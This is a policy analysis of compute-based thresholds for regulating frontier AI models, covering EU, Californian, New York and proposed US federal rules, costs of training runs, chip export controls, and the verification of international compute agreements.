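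## What cheaper training means for safety rules

Most governments that regulate the most capable models identify them by a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. The threshold is a fixed number of FLOP, but the FLOP needed to reach a given capability fall several-fold a year. A later model can therefore have the ability that worried lawmakers but use too little compute for their rule to cover it.

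### Why laws count training compute

A developer chooses the size of a run in advance, so it knows before training starts whether a rule based on training compute will apply. Nobody can measure a capability until the model exists, and even then a test may miss it. A large run also leaves evidence, because it needs thousands of chips for weeks.

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, requires a state agency to consider similar advantages when it reviews the law's definitions. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the agency must weigh whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

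At least among models of similar age, compute has also correlated with capability closely enough for Epoch AI to make rough estimates of a model's compute from its benchmark scores. The correlation is weaker across models with different designs, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

### Thresholds in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act has two thresholds for training compute. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Its provider must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious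 incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its duties are already in force, according to the National Law Review. Any developer of a covered model must publish a basic report on it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law sets no particular safety standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

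New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how amendments signed on March 27, 2026, brought it close to California's law. They kept the 10²⁶ threshold, but the $500 million revenue test now determines which developers have the fuller duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require a yearly outside audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026)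 in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

California had tried a stricter approach in 2024. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* defined the models it covered by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million, and would have had a state agency update that definition every year from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models by size without properly considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI systems, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

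Federal law may replace the state rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. Several proposals in Congress would do that:

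- A House draft from June 2026 would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would bar states from setting their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.
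- A Senate draft would override state laws and let the government block unsafe models, reports Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### What it costs to cross a threshold

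The formula that Denain and Wu use for training runs also converts compute thresholds into dollars. At an assumed 35% utilization, an H100-class chip with a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 80 million GPU-hours, which costs about $160 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Threshold or model | Approximate cost |
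|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU threshold for general-purpose models | $160,000 |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 | $5.3 million |
| 10²⁵ | EU threshold for systemic risk | $16 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B | $61 million |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York threshold | $160 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | $800 million |

The results for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama are close to the earlier figures based on reported GPU-hours. The result for Grok 4 is well above Epoch AI's estimate of about $500 million, perhaps because xAI used 8-bit arithmetic. Crossing the 10²⁶ threshold could cost from $120 million to $560 million, given Denain and Wu's full ranges for pre-training utilization and price.

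DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's threshold. Among the low-budget image models, MicroDiT used about 1/300 of the lower 10²³ FLOP threshold. Alibaba's Z-Image probably exceeded that threshold, since its 314,000 GPU-hours amount to more than 10²³ FLOP at any utilization above 9%.

Under these assumptions, the $100 million test in SB 1047 would have had little effect at first, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP already cost more than that. But if chip performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.49 a year, such a run would cost less than $100 million after about 14 months. From then on, the dollar test would have exempted some runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Unlike a threshold in FLOP, a threshold in dollars exempts larger runs each year as chips improve.

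### The argument that thresholds become obsolete

The argument against compute thresholds is that they will miss more and more of the dangerous models they were meant to cover. It holds that a capability takes less training compute each year after a model first reaches it. Developers can also get the capability by training on a stronger model's outputs, cheaply modifying a downloaded model, or using more compute when they run a model, and thresholds count little or none of this.

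The premise about efficient training has good support in general, although nobody has measured a rate for dangerous capabilities in particular. A serious competitor can be far below a threshold. Z.ai's final training runs over one year cost about $27 million, which by the conversion above is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, a sixth of California's threshold for a single model. GLM-5.3, the model used in the Firefox tests, was released later and may have taken much more compute.

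Distillation creates a larger gap. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP to train on R1's reasoning, one 40,000th of 10²⁶. Another company had trained its base model, using far more compute. The original RAISE Act addressed this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the smaller model cost at least $5 million to build, a figure given in the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. DeepSeek's student cost roughly $4,000, or $14,000 with its data. The final act uses California's definition of a covered model, which has no distillation clause.

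Most rules also don't cover cheap post-training. SB 53 counts a developer's fine-tuning toward a model's total compute, but a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. On a plain reading, someone who downloads a frontier model and modifies it for $10,000 has no duties under the law. The European guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original model. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as DeepSeek-V3's whole training run. VibeThinker-1.5B's post-training took around 5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

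The premise about computing at the time of use is weaker. A user can make a model below the threshold more capable by having it reason for longer or try a problem 32 times, as Weibo did with VibeThinker-3B. But these methods also improve models above the threshold, so the models' ranking often stays the same. They also cost money every time, which limits how widely a user with few chips can apply them.

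Together, the premises show that a fixed threshold can't cover every model with a given capability. It may still identify the models most likely to have a new capability, since new capabilities have mostly appeared first in the leading developers' models, which take the most compute to train. SB 53 has this narrower aim. Its opening findings describe a need to track "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" without burdening smaller companies. They also state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that California may then need another law.

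### A fixed threshold or a falling one

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with exactly 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how its training cost would change with threefold software progress and 1.3-fold hardware progress a year, the rates used in earlier examples.

| Years later | Compute needed for the same capability (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $160 million |
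| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $41 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $11 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $2.7 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $0.7 million |

A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP would miss new models with this capability almost immediately. It would also cover more developers each year as their budgets grew. A company whose largest run takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cross the threshold in about five months if its runs grew fivefold a year, the recent rate for frontier language models. GPT-4 was the first model known to exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, in March 2023, and Epoch AI knew of more than 30 by mid-2025. A fixed threshold can therefore cover ordinary models from large companies while missing dangerous ones from small companies.

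Lawmakers could lower the threshold as the compute needed for a given capability falls. After four years it would have to be 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and many harmless models would exceed it. Training even the small Qwen3-8B took more compute than that. Universities and small companies could afford such runs, but perhaps not the cost of complying with the law. If compliance cost $500,000 per model (an assumption for illustration), it would add 0.3% to the cost of a $160 million run and about 70% to the cost of a $700,000 one.

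Because of this trade-off, no single threshold works for both purposes. A high threshold suits costly duties such as audits and risk plans, while a low one is reasonable only for light duties such as basic documentation. The European Union's two thresholds roughly follow this pattern.

### Revising the thresholds

Most of these laws have a procedure for changing their thresholds. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California policy, supports regular updates and warns that numerical thresholds are "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete". The European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

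California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes every year. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It can only advise, so a change would need a new law.

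Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Rising budgets and cheaper chips can justify a higher threshold, because more developers cross the old one. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a dangerous capability then takes less compute, but the official would have no power to do so. If software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, that compute would fall ninefold over a two-year gap between reviews.

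### Capability tests and rules for companies

A compute threshold can be a first filter that selects the models developers must test, rather than the only measure of whether a model is dangerous. SB 53 works this way for the largest developers, whose plans must describe how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what they will do if it does. OpenAI wants national rules to go further and has called for "mandatory, capability-based" requirements, according to Xinhua.

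If a law had no compute filter, every developer would have to show that its model lacked the dangerous capability, including those training small models for $1,000. Governments can avoid this by testing some models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test open-weight models, and one attempt at a long test can cost less than $50. Designing good tests costs more, but a government can reuse them on many models. The main weakness is that a government that tests a model only after its weights are public can warn people but cannot withdraw the model.

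Another option is to regulate companies by their total spending. Final training runs account for a minority of development compute, so the size of one run is a poor measure of how much research a company does. A spending test also keeps a company from avoiding the law by training one model unusually efficiently.

The FRONTIER Act combines both approaches. It covers only developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations. Fuller duties apply to those with at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years and revenue above $50 million. The heaviest duty, continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization, applies to those with at least $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin argues that spending tests let the bill focus on a handful of companies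 and spare startups.

But DeepSeek-V3 would not bring DeepSeek under the bill, no matter how much the company spent, because the compute test comes first. Z.ai would probably also have been below the $1 billion level in mid-2025, since it had spent $216 million on development compute in the previous year, most of it in the last six months.

A proposed Michigan law, House Bill 4668, uses spending thresholds rather than a compute test. According to the Reason Foundation, it covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. By the estimates in earlier sections, that would include MiniMax and, narrowly, DeepSeek with its $5.6 million run, if a Michigan court could enforce the law against a Chinese company. Like any spending test, it would still miss people who adapt a downloaded model, because someone else paid to train it.

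### Export controls on chips

US export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, so they restrict how much computing power Chinese companies have instead of regulating particular models. Chinese developers could partly avoid the controls by renting NVIDIA chips in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

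Falling costs make such controls less effective at keeping a particular capability out of reach. At the utilization assumed above, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 1,800 H100s for six months. If better software cuts the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the same capability would take about 200 H100s after two years. A few thousand smuggled, stockpiled or rented chips would then be more than enough.

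Controls do more to slow a company that wants to stay near the frontier, because it needs chips for experiments and for serving users as well as for final runs. For example, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely.

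Less frequent releases would increase the average capability lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. The average lag is the lag at release plus half the time between releases, so going from six months between releases to twelve adds three months. The effect on open models as a whole would be smaller if other developers released strong models in between. The forecast is conditional and comes from anonymous sources, and the rule was only weeks old in December 2026.

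Controls on chips may delay progress at the frontier, but they may also make older capabilities cheaper for everyone if, as Brookings argued about DeepSeek, scarcity pushes engineers toward more efficient methods.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

If a capability will become cheap anyway, governments can prepare before it spreads. Pilz and colleagues argue that the developers with the most compute will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. A government that learns about these capabilities early can warn those who need to defend themselves and give them access to the strongest models.

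A high compute threshold is most useful for spotting new dangers early, because it covers the developers likely to see them first. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, so officials may hear about a dangerous capability before the public can use it.

The time available is roughly four to seven months at the lags measured in 2026. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules, and a change to a threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final version is published. A government that starts writing rules when a danger appears may finish after the capability has spread. Lead time helps mainly if testing laboratories, reporting channels and agreements with defenders already exist.

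The lag also helps some defenders more than others. A browser maker can fix a flaw and send the update to most users within weeks. A hospital or water utility with old equipment may need years, which is longer than any lag measured so far.

### Restricting the release of dangerous weights

Nobody can recall published weights, so some people want governments to stop developers from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. Such a restriction could be much narrower than a compute threshold, because it could depend on capability test results.

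The FRONTIER Act would partly achieve this. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A suspension could prevent a planned release of weights, but it would have little effect on copies people had already downloaded.

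The greatest practical difficulty is that the best open-weight models in 2026 came from China, so a US restriction would bind American developers but leave similar Chinese models available. Falling costs also limit how long any restriction can be effective. In the example above, another developer could train a model with the restricted capability for $11 million after two years. A delay is still valuable if defenders use it, and a developer can give them early access before publishing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

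The case for restricting a model is strongest when the model adds a serious danger that other public models do not already pose, defenders need only a limited time to prepare, and the few other developers with similar models also hold back. Withholding a model protects very little when a comparable one is already available.

### What low-cost training makes possible

Cheap training also has benefits, such as research outside the leading companies, that a broad restriction would reduce. The s1 group and Gundlach and colleagues could afford their experiments because each training run was cheap. Researchers who can only send questions to a closed model cannot do such experiments.

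Cheaper training also makes independent safety research easier. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method makes a model deceptive, or how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards, has to train several versions and compare them. If only the leading developers could afford this, the public would have to rely on companies to study the risks of their own products. Independent groups can repeat and check each other's work on small models, although some problems may appear only in large ones.

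Low-cost developers also increase competition by putting pressure on the leaders' prices and giving customers alternatives that they can run privately. SB 53 sets rules for the largest developers and also plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers outside those companies more computing. Supporting small-scale training while regulating the frontier is consistent as long as small models stay well below the level of serious danger. If they reach that level, the case for exempting them becomes much weaker.

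### Verifying international agreements

Some proposals would have countries agree not to train models using more than a certain amount of compute. Each country would then need a way to check that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China could do this.

The proposed inspections would start with the chips. Inspectors would count the chips in data centers and install cameras to check that none were removed, or new chips would report their own location. Each data center would keep a record of its computing work, and inspectors could rerun parts of that work in a facility that both sides trust to check the records. They would then calculate whether the unexplained chip-hours were enough for a forbidden training run.

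Cheaper training makes that last step harder. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 18,000 H100s running for six months at 35% utilization. If software progress cuts the compute needed threefold each year, reaching the same capability in the same time would take 2,000 chips after two years and about 230 after four. The number of unexplained chip-hours that inspectors could safely ignore would shrink at the same rate, and they would need to inspect many more data centers. A violator could also spread a run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium site, and one such site could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in 67 days.

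One of their more promising ideas is to limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry answers to users, but it would be too slow for the group to share the work of a large training run with other chips. But 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in under nine months. As the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, the permitted groups would have to shrink.

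Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because much of its computing goes to generating responses, which looks like serving users. The same is true of distillation, and the student model may need very little training afterward. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover post-training and inference as well as pre-training.

They still think many agreements could be verified with enough political will, partly because physical inspections could begin immediately. Most of the technical methods need years of development. To keep a capability out of reach, members of a compute agreement would have to lower the limit regularly or restrict research into more efficient training, which is much harder to observe than a data center. The agreement would also need more members over time, since a country with a few hundred suitable chips could eventually do what only the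 largest powers can do today.
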